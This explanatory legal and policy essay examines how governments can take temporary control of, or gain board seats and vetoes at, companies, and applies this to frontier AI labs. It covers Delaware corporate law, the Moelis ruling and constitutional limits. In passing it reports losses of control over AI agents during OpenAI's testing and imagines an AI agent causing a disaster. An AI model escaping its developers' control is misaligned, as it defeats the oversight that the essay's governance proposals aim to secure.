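In spring 2025 British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was considering closing the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in Britain that made steel from raw materials. Restarting a furnace that has gone cold can be very expensive or impossible. Parliament met on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act that day.

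The Act lets a minister direct how a company uses its steelmaking assets. If the company refuses, officials can enter the site, by force if necessary, and operate the assets themselves. Disobeying an order can be a crime. The government secured coal and iron ore and kept the furnaces running while Jingye still owned the business.

On 16 July 2026 the government nationalised British Steel under a new Act. Kirka (2026) reports in *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* that an independent evaluation will determine whether Jingye gets compensation. Temporary control had kept the plant open for 15 months but had not provided an owner willing to fund it. The government had to keep funding a business it did not own, which probably made nationalisation more attractive.

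#### Rosneft's German companies

In September 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Germany put its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in charge of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. These companies own most of the refinery at Schwedt, which supplies north-eastern Germany and Berlin's airport. Banks, suppliers and other business partners had begun to avoid the subsidiaries because of their Russian owner, and the government feared that the refinery would stop working.

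Rosneft can no longer give instructions to its two German subsidiaries. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Hinweise zu Rosneft Deutschland GmbH und RN Refining & Marketing GmbH* (2026) explains that the regulator votes the shares, must approve any disposal of assets, and has appointed both managing directors. The Federal Administrative Court upheld the arrangement in March 2023.

The original law allowed a trusteeship for six months at a time, and the government extended this one six times. On 27 February 2026 it moved the trusteeship to a different law that sets no time limit. The trusteeship now continues as long as EU sanctions would otherwise prohibit the companies from doing business and threaten supplies. Rosneft sued over the indefinite trusteeship, but the case was on hold in October 2026, according to *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026).

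The regulator has kept the refinery supplied and its partners willing to trade with it. But long-term investment is harder when nobody knows who will own a company in five years. *PCK in Schwedt*, from the regional newspaper MOZ, describes the trusteeship as an obstacle to developing the industrial site around the refinery.

### A temporary administrator at a frontier lab

An administrator at a lab could stop a release, restrict access to model weights, preserve evidence and shut down an unsafe experiment. These tasks would require the cooperation of perhaps a few dozen security and infrastructure engineers. Continuing the lab's research would require hundreds of specialists, many of whom could find another job within days. California generally does not enforce noncompete agreements, so an administrator there could not rely on them to keep these specialists.

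A government-appointed administrator might meet more resistance at an AI lab than at Scunthorpe, where workers wanted the furnaces to stay open, or at Schwedt, where the refinery's partners wanted a reason to keep trading with it. Lab employees might see the administrator as a threat to their work and their shares, and revolt as OpenAI's staff did when the board fired Altman. If the lab's researchers left for a competitor with weaker safeguards, the government could control the company while the dangerous work continued elsewhere.

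The administrator would therefore do better with the narrow job of securing the models, finding out what happened and paying the staff. Managers who were not involved in the failure could run everything else. Nexperia announced that its finance chief, Stefan Tilger, had become interim chief executive after Zhang's suspension. The order should also specify what would end the administration, such as passing a containment test, or a pause meant to last a month could continue for years.

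Nexperia's experience with its Chinese units suggests another precaution: the government could ask a lab, well before any emergency, for a list of people with access to its technical systems and a rehearsed procedure for replacing them. A lab may have researchers, servers and copies of its weights in several countries, and local managers or courts might not obey an American administrator. The administrator would need control of the systems on the first day, before anyone could copy the weights or change the passwords.

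### What would need a new American law

A lab can agree to an observer, a monitor or a new board committee as part of a contract, a CFIUS review or a settlement, without new legislation. Requiring observers or monitors in every large lab would need a statute.

Requiring labs to admit resident inspectors would also take a statute. A lab could voluntarily let government staff work at its offices, as labs have done with model testing, but it could then ask them to leave. The NRC can insist on access because operating a reactor requires a federal licence, and no comparable licence exists for frontier models.

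American courts can already put someone in charge of a company in some cases. In 2015 a Delaware judge appointed a custodian to sell TransPerfect, a profitable translation company whose two founders could not agree on major decisions. Delaware's custodian law mainly covers deadlocked or abandoned companies, and a stockholder normally files the petition. The law does not let a federal agency ask for a custodian because a well-run board wants to release a dangerous model. In the Netherlands, by contrast, a public prosecutor can ask the Enterprise Chamber for an inquiry in the public interest.

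Giving a federal official temporary control of a lab for safety reasons would almost certainly require an act of Congress. Congress has authorized takeovers in other industries. Regulators can take over a failing bank, and a 2008 law let a federal agency take control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Both were still under that agency's control, known as conservatorship, more than 15 years later.

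## What company law asks of a government-appointed director

Without an act of Congress, a government that wants a vote on a lab's board must work within ordinary company law. American courts judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it is incorporated, wherever its offices are. That state is Delaware for most of the large labs. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, while Alphabet and Meta have long been ordinary Delaware corporations. The exception is SpaceX, which now includes xAI and moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

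Delaware often revises its corporation law. The latest changes, which took effect on 1 August 2026, altered only sections 242, 275 and 312, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), so the rules on boards, governance contracts and public benefit corporations did not change.

### Building the seat into the charter

The basic rule, in section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, is that the board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore take a decision away from the board or make it depend on someone else's consent, as US Steel's does.

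Section 141(d) lets a charter give any class of stock the right to elect one or more directors. The government would hold a share of that class and use it to elect its director. A director has to be a human being, so the government cannot give the seat to an agency. The director does not have to own stock.

The charter can also give a director more or less than one vote, and can vary the number by subject. On a seven-member board, the government's director could have one vote on most matters and seven on the release of a high-risk model, enough to outvote the other six. But that would let the director force a release as well as prevent one. If the government wants only a veto, the charter can require a majority that includes the government's director.

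Several smaller rules affect what the seat is worth:

- **Removal.** Only the class that elected a director can remove that director without cause. If the government holds the class's single share, the other stockholders cannot dismiss its director for being inconvenient.
- **Committees.** A board can delegate most of its authority to a committee of directors. A lab could move release decisions to a committee that the government's director does not sit on, unless the charter guarantees a place.
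- **Decisions without a meeting.** A board can normally act without meeting only if every director agrees in writing. One director can refuse, and so force a meeting.

Changing a charter normally takes a board resolution and then a stockholder vote. Some charters already allow the board to create preferred stock on terms it chooses, which would let a lab issue a golden share without another stockholder vote. Section 102(a)(4) of the Delaware Code requires the charter to grant that authority expressly. A listed lab would also have to follow stock exchange rules, which restrict changes that disproportionately reduce the votes of existing public stockholders.

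Mistakes at this stage can invalidate the rights being granted. In the late 1980s STAAR Surgical, a medical device company, gave its chief executive preferred stock with extra votes in return for guaranteeing the company's debts. Two years later he used the votes to replace the board. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the votes had no legal effect, because the charter allowed the board to create preferred stock but not to give it those voting rights. In a second case it held that the stock itself was void, because the directors had never formally adopted its terms. The court might be more lenient now, but a government should not rely on that to protect its veto.

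### Contracts, and why one share may matter

A government that wants influence quickly may prefer a contract to a charter amendment, because a board can usually sign a contract without asking the stockholders. In 2024 a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company put such contracts in doubt. When the bank went public, it had agreed to get the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis, before taking 18 kinds of action, including adopting a budget, paying a dividend and appointing senior officers. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, found that the directors managed the company only as far as Moelis let them. He applied an old test, whether a contract substantially removes the directors' duty to use their own judgment, and held that most of the restrictions were void.

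Many companies had similar agreements, and within months the legislature added section 122(18) to the Delaware Code's *Powers*, effective 1 August 2024. Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) explain that the legislature wanted to remove the suspicion that such agreements were always invalid. The section lets a company agree with "current or prospective stockholders" not to take certain actions, or to get someone's approval first. The company must receive something in return, and its board decides how much is enough. The contract cannot contradict the charter or include anything that Delaware law would not allow in a charter.

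A government may need at least one share because section 122(18) covers only contracts with current or prospective stockholders. If an agency owns no stock and has no plan to acquire any, the section would not protect its veto, and a stockholder could challenge the veto under the old test. Owning a single share would bring the contract within the section, and a genuine option to buy one probably would too.

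One government office can hold the share while another uses the veto. The contract can require the consent of other "persons or bodies", so the Treasury could own the share while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave or refused consent. The contract should make clear that the government is signing as a stockholder, because the section covers stockholders only in that capacity.

Two other parts of section 122 probably do not help an agency without shares. One lets a company do lawful business that its board finds to be "in aid of governmental authority", but does not relax the rule that the board manages the company. The other lets a company appoint agents, but makes any delegation to them subject to section 141(a), so a lab could not avoid the problem by naming the government as its agent for release decisions.

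An agency can still make ordinary commercial contracts without owning stock. If the Pentagon buys access to a model on condition that the lab gives notice before changing it, the Pentagon restricts the lab as a customer would. A contract that gave the Pentagon approval over the lab's budget would look much more like the Moelis agreement.

#### The Moelis appeal

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling only because the challenge had come too late. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) notes that the stockholder sued nine years after the agreement and that the court did not decide whether the agreement's terms were valid.

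To reach that result, the court distinguished void terms from voidable ones. A void term never has any effect, so a challenger can contest it at any time. A voidable term is in effect until a court sets it aside, and a challenger who waits too long can lose the right to contest it. The court held that the terms were at worst voidable, because Moelis & Company could lawfully have put them in its charter.

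In May 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court's *BRP Group, Inc. v. Wagner* applied the same reasoning to a 2019 agreement that a stockholder had challenged a little more than three years later. The court also noted that she had not alleged any use of the consent rights. A new claim may therefore be possible when a holder does use them. A lab's stockholders might be too late to challenge an old agreement with the government but still be able to challenge the government's refusal to allow a particular release.

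Laster (2026), in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc*, read the appeal more broadly. He concluded that a charter can contain any number of vetoes, that they can cover details as well as major transactions, and that no core of board authority is exempt from them. Laster knows this law well, but he was interpreting a decision that had reversed him and had declined to rule on the terms' validity. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, also sees a more permissive court. In Bloomberg Government's *Delaware High Court Rulings Seen as Staving Off Corporate Exits*, she thinks the justices may be signalling "a new day", and links the Moelis ruling to the court's approval of Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla.

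Goosehead, an insurance company, settled its case by adding an exception to its founders' vetoes. The board can now act without the founders' approval if it reasonably decides that its fiduciary duties require it to, normally after giving them notice and a hearing. A government should be wary of accepting the same exception at a frontier lab. The directors could decide that their duty to stockholders required them to release a model, and the government would then have to argue in court that their decision was unreasonable.

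The table compares the ways of writing down a veto.

| | Charter provision | Contract with a stockholder | Contract with an agency that owns no stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal basis | Sections 141(a) and 141(d) | Section 122(18) | General power to make contracts |
| Approval needed at the start | Board and usually stockholders | Board | Board |
| Later changes | Possible by amendment or merger, unless the terms require the holder's consent | Usually need the government's agreement | Usually need the government's agreement |
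| Main weakness | Existing share classes may block it | It cannot override the charter | A stockholder may persuade a court that it takes over the board's job |

A government with enough bargaining power could use both a charter and a contract. The charter would create the seat and the veto, and the contract would cover matters such as deadlines, test results and the handling of secret information.

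### Whose interests the director serves

A government-appointed director owes the same duty of loyalty as every other director. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), the Court of Chancery said that directors elected by a special class of stockholders have no special duty to that class and must serve the corporation and all its stockholders. A director may share the government's view of a risk, and may have joined the board because of that view, but cannot vote a certain way just because an official tells them to.

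A director is not conflicted merely because the government chose them. Under section 144(d)(3), which Delaware added in 2025, appointment by someone with an interest in a transaction is not by itself evidence that a director lacks independence. At a listed company, a director who meets the exchange's independence rules is also strongly presumed to be independent.

A director's employment by the government is harder to dismiss. A director who worked for the Commerce Department, as the government's director at US Steel does, would have an obvious reason to favour the department if the lab negotiated a contract with it. The lab could reduce the legal risk by disclosing the relationship and having a majority of its disinterested directors approve the contract. A private citizen with relevant expertise would cause fewer of these problems, but the government would have less control over that person.

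### When the government wants a release delayed

Suppose a lab is ready to release a model, and officials want it to spend three more months testing whether the model could help attackers disable power grids. The delay would cost the lab $1.5 billion in profit. The government-appointed director thinks releasing the model immediately carries a 2% risk of a serious attack, which the extra tests would prevent. Such an attack would cost the lab $20 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and would cost other people $200 billion.

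In an ordinary corporation, the director should start with the lab's own losses. A 2% risk of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $400 million, much less than the $1.5 billion cost of waiting. The expected harm to other people is $4 billion, but it counts only as far as it affects the company's long-term value. On these figures, a director who voted for delay purely to protect the public would be putting other interests ahead of the stockholders'.

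The answer could easily change. If an attack would destroy the company and cost its stockholders $100 billion, the expected loss would be $2 billion, and delay would be the better business decision. A director can also properly warn the board that the government might impose an export control if the lab went ahead, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the release would break the law, the directors cannot approve it, even if it would be profitable.

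Courts do not normally check this calculation. Under the business judgment rule, they defer to directors who are informed, have no conflicting interest and act in good faith for the company. A director who explained why an attack would threaten the lab's future would probably be safe, even if the other directors disagreed. But a message such as "I know this is bad for the company, but the department wants it stopped" would put the director at risk.

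Such a director might also have to pay for the mistake personally. Under section 145, a company can cover a director's legal costs and liabilities only if the director acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or not opposed to, the company's best interests. A government could promise to pay instead, but that would give the director another reason to follow its wishes.

Directors' legal protection also depends on the source of the safety evidence. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's own officers, or on outside experts chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf. An unrequested report from a government laboratory may not qualify. The AI company's board could solve this by formally engaging the laboratory before a dispute arises.

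### The same decision at a public benefit corporation

The calculation changes at OpenAI Group and Anthropic because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors have a balancing duty under sections 362 and 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. That duty covers everyone the company's conduct materially affects, including people who would lose power in an attack. The director can therefore weigh the full $4.4 billion of expected harm against the $1.5 billion cost of delay, and vote to wait.

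The other directors could still vote for release. They might think the risk was much smaller, or defenders needed the model urgently. Section 365(b) protects directors who know the facts and have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved their decision. Two directors can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both satisfy the law.

This protection also depends on the director being disinterested. A civil servant who feared losing their job for voting against the department would be less protected than an independent expert who favoured delay for the same reasons. The public benefit named in the charter may also not match what the government wants. Anthropic's charter refers to humanity's long-term benefit, which supports delaying a dangerous model more clearly than it supports, say, denying a safe one to a foreign rival of the United States.

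At OpenAI the $1.5 billion would not count at all, because of the mission-only rule for safety decisions in the 2025 memorandum with California.

#### Who can sue

The people at risk from an attack cannot enforce the balancing duty. Under section 365(b), directors owe them no duty on account of their interests, and under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%.

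If a lab is worth $500 billion, stockholders need $10 billion of its stock (2%) to sue if it is unlisted, but only $2 million (0.0004%) if it is listed. The Foundation and Microsoft each own enough of OpenAI to sue now, but most employees do not. If OpenAI listed its shares, many more investors would qualify.

A golden share worth a dollar would not meet either threshold. If the government wanted to enforce Anthropic's public benefit itself, it could buy $2 million of ordinary stock, although it would need legal authority for the purchase and would have to satisfy the other rules for stockholder suits. Investors who thought the board had delayed a model for too long could sue under the same section. Either plaintiff would have to show that no sensible person could have approved the decision, or that the directors were uninformed or conflicted.

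A charter can make the duty stricter. Normally, a director without a conflict of interest who fails to balance the interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Section 365(c) lets a charter provide otherwise, which would expose directors to greater personal liability. That might make them take public risks more seriously, but it might also make good candidates refuse the job. It would still leave enforcement to stockholders.

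### Whether an agreement can replace the duty of loyalty

In its template for outside directors, the Pentagon tries to remove the conflict by telling them to act only in what they believe to be the US national interest. Verstein describes the programme as asking companies to "waive the duty of loyalty". It is doubtful that Delaware law allows such a waiver. A company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and section 122(18) does not allow a contract to include terms that a charter could not.

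Few people have a reason to challenge the template, which is probably why it hasn't been seriously tested. Many companies with outside directors are subsidiaries whose foreign parent owns all the stock. The parent has signed the agreement and accepted that security will sometimes come before profit. A listed lab could have thousands of stockholders who never signed such an agreement, and one of them might well sue if the government's director helped block a profitable release.

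The Moelis appeal may offer a safer way to get a similar result. The Supreme Court accepted that a charter could require a board to recommend the founder's nominees to stockholders, even though directors normally have a duty to give their honest opinion. Laster concludes that a charter can adjust directors' duties by changing the authority those duties come with. On that reading, a lab's charter could give decisions about specified dangerous capabilities to a committee that had to put security first. This would be narrower than the Pentagon's clause, and investors could read it before buying shares. A federal statute could also displace the state-law duty, with much more certainty than a clause in a negotiated template.

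### What the director can tell the government

Directors have a right to almost all of the company's information because they need it to do their job, but they must normally keep it confidential. Delaware courts make an exception when a stockholder has put a director on the board as its representative. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Court of Chancery said that such a stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director.

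A government that elects a director through its own share has a good argument for that exception, and a much stronger one than an agency that only recommended a candidate. In a 2024 case, the court refused to let the investor Carl Icahn's funds use privileged material from a director at the gene-sequencing company Illumina, even though the director worked for Icahn. The funds had nominated the director but had no right to appoint him, and the public stockholders had elected him.

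Even a stockholder's representative cannot always see or share everything. *Kalisman* describes three ways for a board to withhold privileged material from a director:

- the director agreed to the restriction in advance;
- the board openly formed a committee, without the director, that has its own lawyers;
- the director and the company have become adversaries on the subject, and the director knows it.

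The last of these could come up often at a frontier lab. If the Federal Trade Commission were investigating the lab, the board could reasonably keep its legal strategy from a director who reported to the government. It could also exclude the director from discussions of the lowest price it would accept for a Pentagon contract. Test results for a new model are different, because the government's interest in them is the main reason the director is there.

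The governance agreement should therefore specify which documents the director may pass on, to which office, and for what purpose. For example, it could allow an office to use safety results to assess a model release, but not to negotiate a contract or prepare a lawsuit. Documents an agency holds may also be subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's exemption for confidential business information would protect most of them, but the agreement should require the agency to warn the lab before disclosing any.

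#### Extra rules for a listed lab

At a listed company such as Anthropic, news that a major model will be three months late could move the share price. If the director told the Commerce Department on Monday and the company told investors on Thursday, every official who knew would have inside information for three days. Insider trading law applies to federal employees, as the STOCK Act of 2012 confirms. The department would need to list everyone with access to the information and ban them from trading the company's shares, and perhaps those of its main competitors.

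The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation FD limits selective disclosure by listed companies. It mainly covers disclosure to market professionals and to stockholders who are likely to trade, so a report to a safety office would usually fall outside it. This would be less clear if the government also held ordinary shares that it could sell. The regulation allows disclosure to anyone who has expressly promised to keep the information confidential, so the agreement should include that promise.

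### When a veto makes the government a controlling stockholder

Delaware imposes duties on stockholders who control a company, because they can use it to benefit themselves at the expense of everyone else. A government with a board seat and a long list of vetoes might seem to be in that position. Since 2025, however, section 144 has set a definite test for controlling stockholders. They must have at least one of the following:

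- a majority of the votes in the election of directors;
- the right to choose directors who make up a majority of the board or cast a majority of its votes;
- at least a third of the votes in the election of directors, together with managerial power that makes them as influential as a majority owner.

The government would not meet this test with one golden share, one ordinary board seat and ten vetoes, as at US Steel. More vetoes would not change that, because the third part of the test requires a third of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the OpenAI Foundation both seem to meet it. If the government agreed with another stockholder to act together, the two could count as a control group.

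Unlike a simple veto, extra votes for the government's director could make the government a controlling stockholder. A director with seven votes on a seven-member board would hold a majority of the board's votes. If those votes applied to every decision, the government would meet the definition of a controlling stockholder. If they applied only to dangerous releases, its status would be uncertain, because the definition does not mention control over a single subject.

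Opponents of the Moelis agreement argued that anyone who takes over a board's decisions should also take on its duties. The wording of section 141(a) gives them some support because it lets a charter assign the board's "powers and duties" to someone else. Section 350 already applies a similar rule to small, closely held Delaware companies. Stockholders whose agreement controls the board's discretion take on the directors' liability for those decisions, as FindLaw's *Agreements restricting discretion of directors* sets out. But the Supreme Court did not adopt the argument in Moelis, and Laster reads its silence as a rejection. If he is right, a government can block a lab's decisions without owing the lab's stockholders any duties.

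Controlling stockholders also have more freedom to refuse a change than to impose one. In a 2024 case about Sears Hometown, a retailer, Laster held that a controller who uses its votes to change the company must not knowingly or recklessly harm it, but can generally refuse to vote for a change or to sell its shares. A government that refused consent to a release would have a good argument that it was leaving things as they were. If it used its power to make the lab sell models cheaply to the Pentagon, it would much more clearly be a controller benefiting itself. The lab could protect such a deal by having independent directors or stockholders approve it, or by showing that it was fair.

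Even when the government does have a controller's duties, stockholders may be unable to enforce them. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock's *When the Government Is the Controlling Shareholder* (2010) examines how far Delaware's protections for other stockholders would still work in companies the government controlled after the financial crisis, such as General Motors and the insurer AIG. The main obstacle is sovereign immunity, which prevents people from suing the federal government without its consent. Stockholders could still sue the directors, who have no such general immunity. The government's director might therefore be sued over a decision that officials had wanted, while immunity protected the officials' department.

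The 2025 definition widens the gap because it excludes most governments with vetoes, so they do not owe a controller's duties. Stockholders would have to rely on the terms of the veto, such as a list of permitted reasons for refusing consent and a right to have a court review them.

### The argument that directors must already watch for security risks

Parella and Reyes (2026), in *Corporate Governance as National Security Strategy*, argue that company law can protect national security without putting the government in the boardroom. They rely on the doctrine from the 1996 *Caremark* case, under which directors can be liable if they "utterly" fail to set up any system for reporting serious risks, or set one up and consciously ignore it.

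The most successful *Caremark* suits have involved products and services that the public depends on. Stockholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people, and the directors of Boeing after two 737 MAX crashes. Parella and Reyes think the same duty should make boards watch for failures in critical infrastructure, including digital infrastructure. Their example is a Verizon outage in January 2026, when a software fault left close to 200,000 users without service for hours. Their approach would apply to far more companies than the few in which the government has taken a stake.

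The argument fits frontier labs well in one respect, because losing control of their own agents is a central business risk. A board with no system for learning of such incidents would struggle to defend itself. If OpenAI's stockholders sued over its losses of control during testing, an important question would be which incidents the directors learned of and how they responded.

But the duty is much weaker than a right to stop a release. Stockholders have to prove bad faith, and a poor reporting system is usually not enough. Parella and Reyes acknowledge that successful suits have typically involved a breach of a specific law. State laws such as California's SB 53 give labs some specific duties but do not set a minimum level of safety for models. If a board received a clear warning, discussed it and lawfully decided to release the model anyway, a *Caremark* suit would probably fail.

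The doctrine also applies mainly after harm has occurred. Stockholders bring the case, and any money recovered goes to the company, even if most of the victims were outside it. An investor whose shares had risen in value would have little reason to sue over a risk that had not yet caused harm.

A government-appointed director could use the duty earlier than that, by asking the board to require a report on every loss of control and having the request and the other directors' answer recorded in the minutes. If they refused and an AI agent later caused a disaster, the minutes would be strong evidence that they had known the board was not getting these reports. Directors who understand this may agree to the reports even if they would have voted against a delay.

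## Constitutional and administrative limits on government appointees

Company law lets a lab give the government a board seat or a veto. An American official also needs legal authority to accept one, and the Constitution limits how the official can use it. The table shows how these rules would likely apply to a privately owned lab, though courts have decided few similar cases.

| Question | Leading case | One director | Majority of the board | Veto share |
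|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government have authority? | *Youngstown* (1952) | Yes, if a statute covers the bargain | Probably only with an act of Congress | Yes, if a statute covers the bargain |
| Does the lab become part of the government? | *Lebron* (1995) | No | Perhaps, if the control is permanent | Probably not, but each use of the veto is a government act |
| Can the government influence what a model says? | *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) | By persuasion | By persuasion, and users may gain rights against the lab | Not by threatening to use the veto |
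| Is the appointee a federal officer? | *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) | Probably not | Yes, if the board exercises federal power | Whoever uses the veto may well be |
| Does the government owe compensation? | *Penn Central* (1978) | Unlikely | Possible if the lab did not consent | Possible if the lab did not consent and loses heavily |

### Authority from Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a national steel strike and ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's mills. The companies' presidents were to stay on as managers and follow the secretary's instructions. The companies sued, and less than two months later they won in the Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

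The Court held that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted it had not met them and called the procedure in one too "cumbersome" for the crisis. Congress had also rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have allowed seizures in labour emergencies. Truman's position as commander in chief did not give him the power either.

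Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer has been more influential than the majority opinion. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president defied Congress. A president who ordered a lab to seat an official because its next model seemed dangerous would be in much the same position as Truman when he seized the steel mills. If the lab agreed to the seat, there would be no seizure, but the agency making the agreement would still need a statute authorising it to do so.

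Opponents of such a bargain could cite an amendment, described by Harrell, that two senators proposed in 2022 to make chipmakers receiving CHIPS Act grants give the government shares or the right to buy them. The Senate did not adopt it, but this is weaker evidence than the 1947 vote because Congress can decline to require something without meaning to forbid it. Opponents could also use the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to "speak clearly" before an agency makes decisions of vast economic or political significance. A veto over every frontier model would be more vulnerable to that argument than one board seat at one lab.

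A board majority could also breach the Government Corporation Control Act, which forbids establishing or acquiring a corporation to act as an agency without specific authority (U.S. Code, *Establishing and acquiring corporations*). In 1998 GAO concluded that the Federal Communications Commission had broken this rule by having a private association set up corporations to run subsidy programmes. Harrell reports that the executive branch has read the Act as a possible bar to controlling stakes, while the one court to consider its scope seemed more lenient. A majority might count as acquiring the company, particularly if the government used the lab to carry out public policy, but a single seat or a veto share probably would not.

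### Challenging a CFIUS condition

CFIUS has clearer authority than most agencies because its statute expressly allows it to impose conditions. The main precedent on judicial review of CFIUS decisions is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon in 2012 without first asking for approval. President Obama ordered it to sell them.

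The statute prevents courts from reviewing the president's decision to block a deal or his findings about the threat. But the D.C. Circuit held that courts could review whether the process had been fair, and that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property. The government argued that Ralls had bought the projects knowing the president might intervene, but the court replied that Ralls's property rights under Oregon law were complete once the purchase closed, and that the government could not weaken them by announcing that it might take them away. The court sent the case back, and the parties settled in 2015.

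A foreign investor that already owned shares in a lab could claim the same right, but might gain little from it, because the president could read the investor's response and then make the same decision, which no court could review.

*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* argues that US Steel's golden share would survive a lawsuit. Courts can review the terms of a national security agreement, because the statute exempts only the president's own actions and findings from review. But the terms only have to resolve the security concern, and the executive branch decides what that concern is. The article identifies no constitutional right of the company that the terms restrict, and no sign that the process was unfair. If the process had been unfair, the government could repeat it properly and reach the same result.

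The article acknowledges that, because *Ralls* dealt only with fair process, a court might read it as excluding other constitutional claims, such as one based on free speech. It also acknowledges that officers or employees might be able to sue over their own rights. TikTok argued in 2020 that a CFIUS action had exceeded the government's authority and taken its property, but the case ended without a ruling on either claim.

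The argument is persuasive for a ban on closing steel plants but less persuasive for conditions on an AI lab. The statute requires that the foreign stake cause the threat, and the president's freedom to decide what threatens national security does not show that a 5% stake did so. Unlike a ban on closing plants, a condition on a model's output could also restrict the company's freedom of speech.

### When a company becomes part of the government

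The Constitution mostly restricts governments, not private companies. A lab can stop its model from discussing a politician, or search users' conversations for signs of misuse, without violating anyone's constitutional rights. If government appointees turned the lab into part of the government, users could challenge both practices in court as unconstitutional.

The leading cases concern Amtrak, the passenger railway that Congress set up as a company and declared not to be a government agency. Amtrak had rejected a billboard display by the artist Michael Lebron because it was political. In the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the justices held that Congress's declaration did not settle whether Amtrak had to respect free speech. A corporation is part of the government for this purpose if the government:

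- created it by a special law;
- did so to pursue governmental objectives;
- keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

Freight railways argued that Amtrak was a private company, so Congress could not give it the power to help write punctuality standards that affected them. In *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the claim that Amtrak was private, citing how closely the government controlled it. The transportation secretary held most of its stock and sat on its nine-member board, and the president appointed seven of the other directors. Amtrak had received more than $41 billion in subsidies over 43 years, and Congress required it to keep a route between Louisiana and Florida.

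A private lab with one government-appointed director has very little in common with Amtrak. Adding several more would probably not make the lab part of the government if they remained a minority. In *Hack v. President and Fellows of Yale College* (2000), students argued that Yale was a state institution because Connecticut's governor and lieutenant governor held two of the 19 seats on its governing board. A federal appeals court ruled that Yale was private. AIST's *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors* (2025) lists seven directors at US Steel before the government named its own, so the government is far from a majority there too.

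A government majority on a lab's board would be a harder case. Private founders created today's labs, so a court that applied all three parts of the *Lebron* test would still treat them as private. The test also requires the government's control to be permanent. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae* (2017), the D.C. Circuit held that conservatorship had not made the mortgage company part of the government, because the government's control was meant to be temporary. An expiry date on the government's control would therefore help to keep a lab legally private.

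The Constitution would bind an official who used a veto share in a lab, even though the share would not make the lab part of the government. A court can also treat a company's decision as the government's if an official forced the company to make it. For example, if an official refused to approve a model until the lab banned a religious group from using it, members of that group could challenge the ban.

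Members of Congress cannot hold the veto themselves. In 1986 Congress let a regional authority take over two Washington airports, on condition that a review board of nine members of Congress could veto the authority's decisions. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1991, in *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for the Abatement of Aircraft Noise*. Although Virginia and the District of Columbia had created the authority and agreed to the veto, the Court held that the board exercised federal power, because Congress had required it in order to protect federal interests. The same reasoning could apply to a veto in a lab's charter if federal law required the lab to adopt it.

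### Pressure over what a model may say

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. Officials can criticise a speaker and try to persuade others to agree, but they cannot suppress views they dislike by threatening to punish the speaker or companies that deal with it.

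Courts distinguish persuasion from a threat by considering the official's power over the company, the wording and tone of the message, whether the company took it as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. An official who can block a model's release has power over the company, so even a casual complaint about how the model discusses immigration could seem threatening. A government-appointed director with one board vote has less power to threaten the company, unless the director's department also regulates it.

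Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a model's output. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as the company's own expression. A lab's choices about how its model answers political questions seem similar. But in 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling early in a case over a teenager's death, declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Either way, the government would have a stronger legal case for testing whether a model helps people make pathogens than for testing it for political bias.

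The government cannot avoid constitutional limits by getting a lab to agree to an appointee. Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, it may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could refuse the benefit for other reasons. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), groups that received federal money to fight HIV had to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for but could not require the groups to adopt its opinion as their own.

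For example, the Pentagon could buy a model that refused to discuss politics with its staff, but it could not make the purchase conditional on the lab changing the political answers it gave the public. Many demands are less clear-cut, and the two courts in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon disagreed about whether the government had punished speech or merely responded to the company's refusal of a contract term.

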